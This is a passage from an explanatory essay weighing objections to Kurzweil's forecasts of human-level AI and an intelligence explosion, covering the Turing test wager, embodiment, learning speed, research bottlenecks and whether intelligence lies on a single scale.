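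Computers can also find differences that people miss. Hager and colleagues report that GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, identified the human conversation in 89 percent of the pairs, compared with 55 percent for the original human interrogators. The wager's judges may not use such a program, so a computer could win Kurzweil the bet even if software could easily recognise its messages.

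### Whether anyone has won

The wager appears to remain open in late 2026. In April, its web page still listed both possible recipients of the money. In May, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that Kurzweil stood by his prediction that a machine would pass in 2029. None of the published experiments followed the bet's rules, so they cannot settle it.

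Barnett (2020), in *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether Kurzweil would win his wager, and in October 2025 they gave him an 85 percent chance. Users of the site also forecast when an AI would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. The middle forecast was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of 2029, so forecasters seem to think the wager's rules are easier to meet. They favour Kurzweil, but he could be right that a machine will pass and still lose because it does so a year or two late.

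### How much unwritten knowledge is in text

Kapor's argument about books has held up worse than his bet. He expected a judge to identify the machine by asking about human experience. Jones and Bergen found that such questions were among the least effective, and suggest that this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Kapor also expected the machine to fail because of what it could not know. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were most often right when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something they thought an AI would know.

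Feelings were less of an obstacle than he supposed, at least in a short chat. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mentioned a witness's style and way of conversing far more often than knowledge or reasoning. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that a statistical model could predict interrogators' choices from linguistic features alone. To satisfy such judges, a machine has to write the way people with feelings write, and it can learn to do so from their writing.

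One result favours Kapor. The students were better than the online participants at spotting the machines, which Dolan attributes to common ground such as details of campus life. People who share a place know things about it that nobody has published.

The wager's format weakens Kapor's argument, however, because a judge who communicates by text can test only for tacit knowledge that affects what people type. Billions of pages of human writing contain traces of such knowledge, and a network trained on those pages may learn it without anyone having stated it. People cannot write down all they know, as Kapor said, but he wrongly inferred that a machine could learn from their writing only what they had deliberately put there.

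His best remaining reply is that some knowledge affects people's answers to new questions but has left too few traces for a machine to learn it. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Robert French proposed questions that would test for such knowledge. A judge might ask candidates to rate "Flugly" as a name a child might give a teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. People answer from a lifetime of unexamined associations, and French thought only a machine that had lived as they do would give matching answers.

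Researchers have since tested language models on similar judgments. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked models to rate the similarity of colours, sounds and tastes from written descriptions. The models' ratings correlated with people's, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models agreed with people well on qualities unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory qualities, and least on movement, such as how much an action involves the hand or the foot. Models also trained on images did better on visual qualities.

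Text contains much of what Kapor thought was missing from it, but less about the body than about anything else. A language model can explain Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle, but it may not be able to ride one. Robotics researchers had been asking about that kind of ability for decades.

### Why roboticists expected bodies to matter

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots that had no central model of their surroundings. Most other robots used their sensors to build an internal map, planned a route on it, and then moved, which was slow and failed when anything changed. Brooks connected sensing directly to action, in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. Each layer worked by itself, and a higher one could override those below. He argued that a robot that can look at the world does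 not need a detailed model of it.

Brooks supported this approach with the history of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He concluded that moving and sensing were the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning were fairly simple to add once an animal could do both. His method produced robots that walked like insects, and it contributed to the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also tried to reach human abilities this way with a humanoid robot called Cog, but the project ended in the early 2000s without coming close.

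Moravec, the forecaster who expected brain-level hardware by 2010, made a similar observation in 1988. Computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement had improved through hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract thought was recent and only seemed hard because people are not very good at it.

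Brooks's and Moravec's arguments both give a reason to expect machines to acquire physical skill late. Brooks's also implies that language and reasoning depend on physical skill. Language models are strong evidence against that, because they write, translate and prove theorems without any physical skill. They are not evidence against Moravec's paradox, which doesn't claim that machines need bodies to reason.

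Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Free University of Brussels, applied the case for embodiment to the singularity. In a 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he argued that a "brain in a vat" could not make itself superintelligent. He thought intelligence comes from constant, rich exchange with the outside world through sensing and acting, so a closed system that only redesigns its own program has nothing to correct its mistakes. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain. This resembles one of Vinge's routes to the singularity, in which large computer networks become superhuman together with their users.

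Heylighen's argument works against a machine cut off from the world, but the leading AI systems search the web, run programs and exchange messages with enormous numbers of people. Some kinds of feedback also don't require a body. When a model submits a faulty proof in Lean, the program's rejection corrects the error as reliably as a collision corrects a robot. His argument still holds where only an experiment can supply the correction, as in much of biology and engineering, and improvement there can go no faster than the experiments.

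### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun makes a more recent version of the case. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found AMI Labs. He argues that systems trained on text lack a model of the physical world. Such a model would predict, for example, what will happen if you push a glass towards the edge of a table, and a machine could use its predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one.

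LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. A large language model trains on about the same number of bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that no amount of text can replace what children learn by watching.

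The comparison shows how much information vision provides, but not how much of it a mind needs. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes are repetition. Children born blind receive none of them, yet they develop normal intelligence and gain a good understanding of objects through touch, movement and conversation. This counts against LeCun's emphasis on sight, but some contact with the physical world may still be necessary.

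His research also suggests that machines could fill the gap with fairly little data from robots. In 2025 his team at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video by having it predict hidden parts of each clip. They then added less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model could control arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. It is still far less capable than a child, but its training is the kind of learning by observation that Kurzweil described to Kapor in 2002.

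Training on text helps robots too. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a robot controller built on a network already trained on text and images from the web. Robots using it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. After training in about a hundred homes, the system did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. General knowledge about plates and sinks evidently transfers to robots, so book learning and bodily skill are less separate than Kapor thought.

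### A separate date for physical skill

Robots now work in ordinary workplaces, but mostly at narrow jobs. Figure, a robot maker, says its humanoids loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. At the end of that year, the winning entry in a contest of 50 simulated household chores scored 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. None of these machines has the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, which Brooks listed in 2008 among the abilities a human-level machine would need.

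Brooks still expects this to take a long time. In a September 2025 essay he argued that humanoids will not become dexterous by watching videos of people at work, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and nobody has a large dataset of their signals. The success of text-trained models has not refuted this version of Kapor's argument. Robots need this physical knowledge to hold objects without dropping them, and it has not been written down.

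Driving shows how long the step from demonstration to everyday use can take. In 2007 six driverless cars completed a course through mock city streets in a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. If household robots also took thirteen years from the time π0.5 first worked in unfamiliar kitchens, they would be in general use around 2038. They could arrive sooner, since investors are spending heavily and a dropped plate is less serious than a crash, or later, because homes vary more than roads do. Industry plans are also gradual. In January 2026 Hyundai said it would use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid to sort parts at its factory in Georgia from 2028 and to assemble components by 2030.

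These dates matter to Kurzweil because his idea of human-level intelligence includes moving through the physical world. A machine that passed under the wager's rules in 2029 would win him the bet without meeting that definition. The dates matter less for a runaway in software, since a machine can write and test programs without hands. But a runaway that also needed new chip factories, power stations and laboratories would depend on people to build them until robots could.

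## How fast intelligence can grow by learning

Some critics argue that people acquire most of their intelligence through training, experience and culture. They say a machine with better hardware would still have to go through that process, so its intelligence could not grow at the speed of its hardware. Jeff Hawkins took this view in 2008, based on his theory of the brain.

### Hawkins's theory

In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins argued that the neocortex learns patterns and uses them to predict what it will sense next. Dayan, a neuroscientist who shared many of Hawkins's hunches, reviewed the book in *Palmistry* (2004). He was "caught between commendation and consternation" because Hawkins had stated starkly what specialists see as more subtle.

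Hawkins later gave a more detailed account in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019), which begins with grid cells, the cells that help animals find their way. A grid cell fires whenever a rat reaches any of several evenly spaced places in a room. One group of these cells can't identify the rat's location, because the pattern repeats, but several groups with different spacings can. If each group distinguishes 20 places, ten groups together distinguish 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The cells track the rat's location even in the dark, because they receive a copy of the commands that move its body.

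Hawkins's team proposed that similar cells exist in every column of the neocortex. A column is a patch of about a square millimetre that runs through the neocortex's full depth. A column that receives input from a fingertip would track where the fingertip is on a coffee cup. As the finger moves, the column links each location to what the finger feels there, and it can then predict what the finger will feel next. If the column has already learned the cup and a company's logo, it can learn a cup with that logo on it by storing only the logo's position relative to the cup. Many columns learn the same cup in parallel, so Hawkins calls this the Thousand Brains Theory.

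The theory is unproven. Experimenters have found signs of grid-like cells in parts of the human neocortex, but nobody has shown that every column has them. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear where information about movement enters the neocortex. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded in 2021, Hawkins accepted that a column might hold only part of a model of the cup.

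If Hawkins is broadly right, a larger or faster cortex learns better but starts out knowing nothing. It has to explore cups to understand them, and it needs separate training to become good at surgery or chip design. If a machine designed a superior successor, the successor would therefore still have to be educated. Hawkins's 2008 objection follows from this. In Zorpette and Horgan, he lists time, along with matter and energy, among the resources that exponential growth consumes.

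But the theory doesn't determine how long an education takes. Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the movement can be virtual, and that a machine could explore the internet by following links. Such a machine would move far faster than a finger. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) describes machines made of "learning modules" modelled on cortical columns, and its full title calls their learning "rapid". Hawkins also didn't think his theory meant that intelligent machines were far off. In *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), he expected researchers to finish that job in less than five years, which was even more optimistic than Kurzweil's forecast.

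### Chollet's case

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, extended the argument from the brain to its surroundings. In his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", he objected to the idea that a brain in a jar could grow smarter regardless of its situation. He later defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

Chollet suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands, a mouth and a moving head. He also wrote that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, although he admitted that the evidence is scarce. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. People with exceptional IQs today don't achieve exceptional control over the world, so Chollet concluded that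 our environment limits us more than our brains do.

Chollet then applied this to AI research, arguing that no individual could create superhuman AI, though civilization as a whole might, using its books, computers and science. He inferred that no single AI could create a better one either. He added that civilization has long been improving its own problem-solving tools, yet scientific progress has been roughly linear. In his example, physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

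In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. These are useful names for the two things Chollet wants to distinguish. Human intelligence has changed little, so it can't by itself explain how people went from stone tools to spacecraft. An intelligence explosion in an individual machine would matter less if most problem-solving power lies in techne.

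### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best argument is that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it, or needing it to arrive slowly. If an AI takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body, having to learn doesn't slow it down much.

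His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It played far above human level after three days and 4.9 million games, without the centuries of recorded games and the stronger players that human masters learn from. A person who played eight one-hour games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play that many.

This result partly supports Chollet and Hawkins, because the program's skill came from an enormous amount of experience. It also shows that a program can gain that much experience in days. But the program could practise that fast only because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. Nobody has a simulator that exact for a living cell or a company, so we can't assume that a machine would master biology or business as quickly.

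Yudkowsky also had a good answer to the argument from high IQ. Albert Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so we can't infer the effects of a much larger difference from the small differences among humans. The argument from high IQ is like concluding that no human could reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

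Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He took this to mean that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky replied with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule learns any bias, and if the coin is fair, it does only slightly worse than a fixed guess of 50 percent. The rule would be useless in a world without patterns, but our world has patterns, so the theorem doesn't prevent one learner from being much more general than another.

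Yudkowsky was less persuasive about civilization. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Yudkowsky used this to argue that many brains don't combine efficiently. But Kasparov had learned from generations of other players, so his victory was also a product of the culture that Chollet had in mind.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blamed human bureaucracy. Scientific problems also seem to be getting harder. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A machine without bureaucracy would still face the same difficulty.

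Chollet was wrong, however, to claim that systems which improve themselves cannot grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy is such a system and grows exponentially. That doesn't show there will be an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth can be slow. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. It grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double.

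### Learning once and copying

Each generation of people has to relearn nearly everything. Yudkowsky considered this a weakness of brains that machines don't have to share, because a machine's knowledge can be copied. Hawkins also expects that what one AI learns will be easy to transfer to others, according to Shortform's summary of his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*.

Developers already train a language model by running many copies on different pieces of text and combining the adjustments at every step, so the network learns from all the pieces at once. When training ends, they can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and none of the copies has to repeat the training. This greatly weakens the claim that gaining experience must be slow, at least where the experience exists in digital form.

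Copying is harder when the design changes. The connection strengths of one network generally don't fit a network with a different structure, so developers usually have to train the new one, though the old one can produce training examples. Training a leading model takes months. If thirty successive redesigns each needed three months of training, training alone would take seven and a half years, no matter how quickly the machines designed them. Hawkins's point about education therefore holds in a weaker form, because training sets a minimum time for each generation, but that minimum is closer to a few months than to the length of a human childhood.

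### Ability as accumulated content

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson thinks that ability consists mostly of many separate pieces of content, such as facts, methods and specialised tools, and that a clever overall design contributes less. If 10,000 pieces mattered equally, a discovery that doubled the value of one would raise total ability by only 0.01 percent. Hanson therefore expected improvement to come from many contributors over a long time and doubted that one project could suddenly overtake everyone else. He admired Douglas Lenat's Cyc project because Lenat had seen how much knowledge a machine would need.

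Language models provide evidence for both sides. One general training method improved performance on a huge variety of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must add each ability separately. But the method needed trillions of words that people had already written, so Hanson was right that content is important. The two sides now disagree about what happens when machines have learned most of what people have recorded and have to produce new content themselves.

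Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans took a similar position in *Science* in 2025. They argued that large AI models are better understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, than as intelligent agents. Such technologies let people use information that other people have gathered. On this account, a bigger model is more like a better library than a better mind. It can make its users far more capable, but it won't necessarily produce new knowledge on its own.

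Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, had experimental evidence for part of this. In 2023 she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot with a round base. The models chose the teapot less often than the children did. Those models are now old, and the AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 2026 shows that a model can contribute something people had not already written down. The comparison with cultural technologies still explains well where models get most of their abilities, but it no longer supports a firm limit on what they can discover.

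### Kelly on thinkism

Discovering new knowledge may require experiments. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this central to his objection in The Technium's *Thinkism*. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

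Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and greater intelligence won't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers have to test them against the real processes, which happen at their own speed. According to Shortform, Hawkins also argues that physical research limits how fast a machine could gain knowledge.

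Kelly mocked a scenario in which a superhuman AI solved protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than biologists could have measured. But DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over about half a century. A simulation can replace many experiments once people have done enough of them to train it, but a predicted shape still doesn't show whether a drug is safe.

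Kelly's argument casts little doubt on the arrival of human-level AI. He thinks a smarter-than-human machine could well appear before 2045, but he denies that it would quickly bring immortality or advanced nanotechnology.

### How much waiting slows research

One can calculate how much the waiting matters. Suppose a fraction w of research time goes on waiting for the world, and machines do the rest k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

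1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If 30 percent of the time is spent waiting and the rest runs 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.30 + 0.70/100), or about 3.26. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 1/0.30, or about 3.33, because the waiting would take as long as before.

| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if the rest runs 1,000 times faster |
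|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 34 | 48 |
| 10 percent | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 30 percent | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 percent | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster. By this formula, he was assuming that they would spend slightly less than 2 percent of their present working time waiting. His reason for such a low figure was that fast thinkers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. They could also run more experiments side by side. AI researchers can therefore partly choose what share of their time they spend waiting, since most of their experiments are computer programs. Medical researchers who need to know whether a treatment works after five years have much less choice.

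Waiting also changes the earlier example of thirty redesigns, in which the first took three years and each later one took half as long as the one before, for a total of just under six years. Suppose instead that 30 percent of the original three years is waiting that stays the same in every redesign, and only the rest halves. The waiting then adds up to 27 years and the remaining work to about four, for a total of 31 years. That is much faster than the ninety years people would need, but far from overnight.

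Each redesign may also take more work than the last, as Allen and Greaves's complexity brake implies. The sequence accelerates only if that work grows more slowly than the machines' speed, and Bloom's figures for chips suggest that it may not.

### AI research in 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also reported no sustained doubling of progress.

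These findings are compatible. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, machines would have to make half the work take no time. The calculation is crude, since a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. But it shows why a rapid rise in the machines' share of the work can come well before a large increase in speed.

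The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even people with no stake in the answer can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. Those tools are long out of date, so the result doesn't show how useful current ones are, but it is a good reason to want measurements from outside the laboratories.

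### Before and after human-level AI

Even if intelligence comes from learning, that should not delay the first human-level machine much, because developers can already train a model on many lifetimes' worth of reading in a few months. The need to learn would delay it only where the necessary experience hasn't been recorded and can't be simulated well, as with the sense of touch that robots need. Chollet's point about civilization doesn't imply much delay either, because the engineers trying to build the machine already benefit from civilization.

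It has much more effect on the sixteen years that Kurzweil allows between 2029 and 2045. Training each new generation, running experiments and building equipment all take time that faster thinking can't remove, so a runaway that would otherwise take months could take decades. Progress could also be uneven. Software and mathematics might advance at extraordinary speed while medicine and manufacturing improved only a few times faster than they do now. Good would probably have called that an intelligence explosion, but Kelly's readers might reasonably think the singularity hadn't started if there was still no cure for ageing.

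## Whether "human level" is a point on a scale

Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and then go far beyond it. His forecast assumes that people and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Several critics deny that such a scale exists. If they are right, a date for human-level AI means little until the forecaster names the abilities it covers.

### Kelly's many dimensions

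Kevin Kelly makes this objection in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He says that technical people tend to picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses higher up and future machines higher still. He compares this to the old idea that evolution is a ladder from fish to humans. Every living species comes from an equally long line of survivors, so in his view a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

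Kelly asks how anyone would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody has a measure for this. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but people easily outdo it at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects engineers to create hundreds of new kinds of thinking that are different from human thinking but not superior to it, just as they built aeroplanes with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones.

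He also argues that improving a design in one respect makes it worse in another, so no single machine will do everything better than people. Machines have long outperformed people at running, lifting and cutting, but two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level in a hierarchy like the neocortex's takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms, so exponentially growing effort adds levels at a steady pace. He said his 2029 date still looked "comfortable". Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. Steady progress does fit badly with a runaway, but it could still meet the 2029 date.

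### Better at everything

CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* answers Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs different skills: running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is better at all of them than the post's author, and so is better at the job. Intelligence could likewise have many dimensions, and a machine ahead of us in all of them would be smarter than us however we weighted them.

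This refutes Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless, but being ahead in everything is a demanding condition. Suppose intelligence consists of twenty abilities and a machine has a 90 percent chance of beating people at each. If the chances are independent, its chance of beating them at all twenty is only about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). If the abilities tend to rise together, the chance is much higher. A reader of the post also pointed out that we know which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has an agreed list for intelligence, so a critic can always add an ability that machines lack.

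CITP concludes that if machine intelligence remains multidimensional, machines will surpass us gradually, in one dimension after another. On this view, superhuman AI is possible but would not arrive on a single date.

### Distances on the scale

A ranking is enough to say that a machine has passed us, but predicting how quickly it will do so also requires measuring the distances between levels of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine with human-level intelligence would probably become far more intelligent soon afterwards. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the necessary measurements were missing. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he objected that Bostrom wrote differential equations for intelligence as if it had a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". He argued that the case for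 a rapid transition is much weaker without that idealisation.

Bostrom had borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky, in which the gap between a village idiot and Albert Einstein is tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a human. Davis agreed, but he denied that AI researchers would therefore cross the smaller gap sooner. He argued that they know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share.

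MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom had called the single dimension a simplification and offered his equations only as illustrations. Bostrom had also written that a mind's abilities could instead be represented as a surface in a space of many dimensions. This answers the charge that he believed intelligence was a single quantity. It is weaker support for the claim that the step from ordinary to exceptional ability is short, and the evidence from games on that claim is mixed. AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole human range at Go within three days. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later.

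### Whether people are general

Forecasters often use "general" to describe the intelligence that people have and machines still lack. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in 2011 that even a perfect copy of a human mind would not be a general intelligence, because many animals and machines can sense or calculate things that we cannot. He pointed out that people once took mental arithmetic as a main sign of intelligence, and that machines now do quadrillions of sums for each one a person does in their head. In his view, particular operations such as arithmetic grow exponentially for a time, but intelligence in general does not.

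Szabo also predicted that specialised machines would easily beat a general one in the marketplace. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the leading companies sell single models that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. A general model can also use specialised programs, as a person uses a calculator.

Yann LeCun revived the argument on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said people play terribly because they lack the memory and speed to search through the possible moves.

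Demis Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. But he said that brains, like Turing machines (mathematical models of computers with unlimited memory), are general, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

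*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, replies that real brains have little time and memory. A person who examined one chess position per second would need more than six years to get through as many as Deep Blue did in one second, so an ability that people have "given enough time" may be useless to them.

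They also say that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A question with sixty yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁸ cases, so there are 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ rules for answering it. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections that each store ten bits has only 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ settings, so it can represent almost none of those rules. But nearly all the rules it can't represent are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

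LeCun is right that people are not universal, and Hassabis did not claim that they were. Hassabis's standard is too low to separate minds from much simpler machines, since an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run a program that learned anything computable. The dispute has little effect on when machines might reach human-level intelligence. LeCun believes they can reach it, according to Columbia Engineering, and dislikes only the word "general". Fortune (2026) reported in January that both men doubted that large language models were a path to it, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AI.

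### The general factor in people

The best evidence for a scale comes from tests on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. Researchers now measure *g* as the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people.

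How much of the variation in test scores a total score captures depends on how closely the tests correlate. If every pair of k tests has a correlation of r, the total accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k of the variation. Ten tests with correlations of 0.4 give (1 + 3.6)/10, or 46 percent, which is typical of people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research on this general factor, *g*. Independently constructed sets of tests give values of *g* that correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts educational attainment and job performance well.

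But the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor doesn't require a general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. Ten such tests produce a general factor that accounts for 55 percent of the variation.

The factor also compares people only with other people. An IQ of 100 is the human average, and each 15 points is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. MIRI quotes Bostrom's remark that if an AI somehow had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. That score would be about 424 standard deviations above the average, and the AI might be a collection of programs that could solve IQ puzzles and do little else.

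### A formula for any agent

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that does not depend on people. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, meaning any situation a computer program could generate in which the agent acts and receives observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and Σ adds up the results for all computable environments. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit.

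For example, an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13. An agent that earns rewards of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one scores 8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 7.3, in units of 2⁻¹³. An agent that earns 0.5 and 1.0 scores 8 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 5.0. If these were the only environments, the formula would rank the first agent higher, even though the second does much better in the more complex environment.

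The formula puts people, octopuses and programs on one scale, but no one can work out their positions. No program can calculate K for every environment, and K depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of language can put any computable agent arbitrarily close to the top or the bottom of the scale. The formula therefore shows that a single scale is logically possible, but it doesn't determine where human level is.

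It also ignores the resources needed to succeed. Muehlhauser (2012) therefore defines intelligence as optimization power (the ability to shape the world according to one's preferences) divided by the resources used. If two machines achieve the same results, the one that needs less computing counts as more intelligent. This definition avoids treating humans as the standard, but no one can calculate intelligence this way without a unit of optimization power.

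### Chalmers's argument without a scale

Chalmers (2010) argues that an intelligence explosion does not require a general measure of intelligence. It needs one ability, G, that helps a system create systems with more of G, and another ability, H, that people care about and that grows when G grows enough. G might be programming skill, for example, and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

Suppose each system can build a successor whose G is greater by a fixed ratio. If the ratio is 2, seven generations increase G more than a hundredfold. If the ratio is 1.1, the same increase takes 49. H doesn't have to grow at the same rate, as long as a large enough increase in G eventually brings an increase in H.

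Chalmers accepts that improving one ability in machines might not improve the other abilities we care about, which he calls a correlation obstacle. For example, machines could become superb programmers without becoming much better at making peace. But his argument needs the abilities to be correlated in only one type of system that people can build, not in all possible minds. It would also be enough if machines that were better at programming could design other systems that had the other abilities.

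This is a good answer to Kelly, since a runaway in programming could matter enormously even if "smarter than humans" had no meaning. But it still depends on the fixed ratio. Chalmers considers a case where a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations there are.

A ratio also requires a scale for G. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as its logarithm. But some abilities have natural units. For example, the ability to train models efficiently can be measured by the computing needed to reach a given accuracy, and halving that amount means the same thing at any level.

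### One number for many benchmarks

Researchers have since put the machines themselves on a line. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

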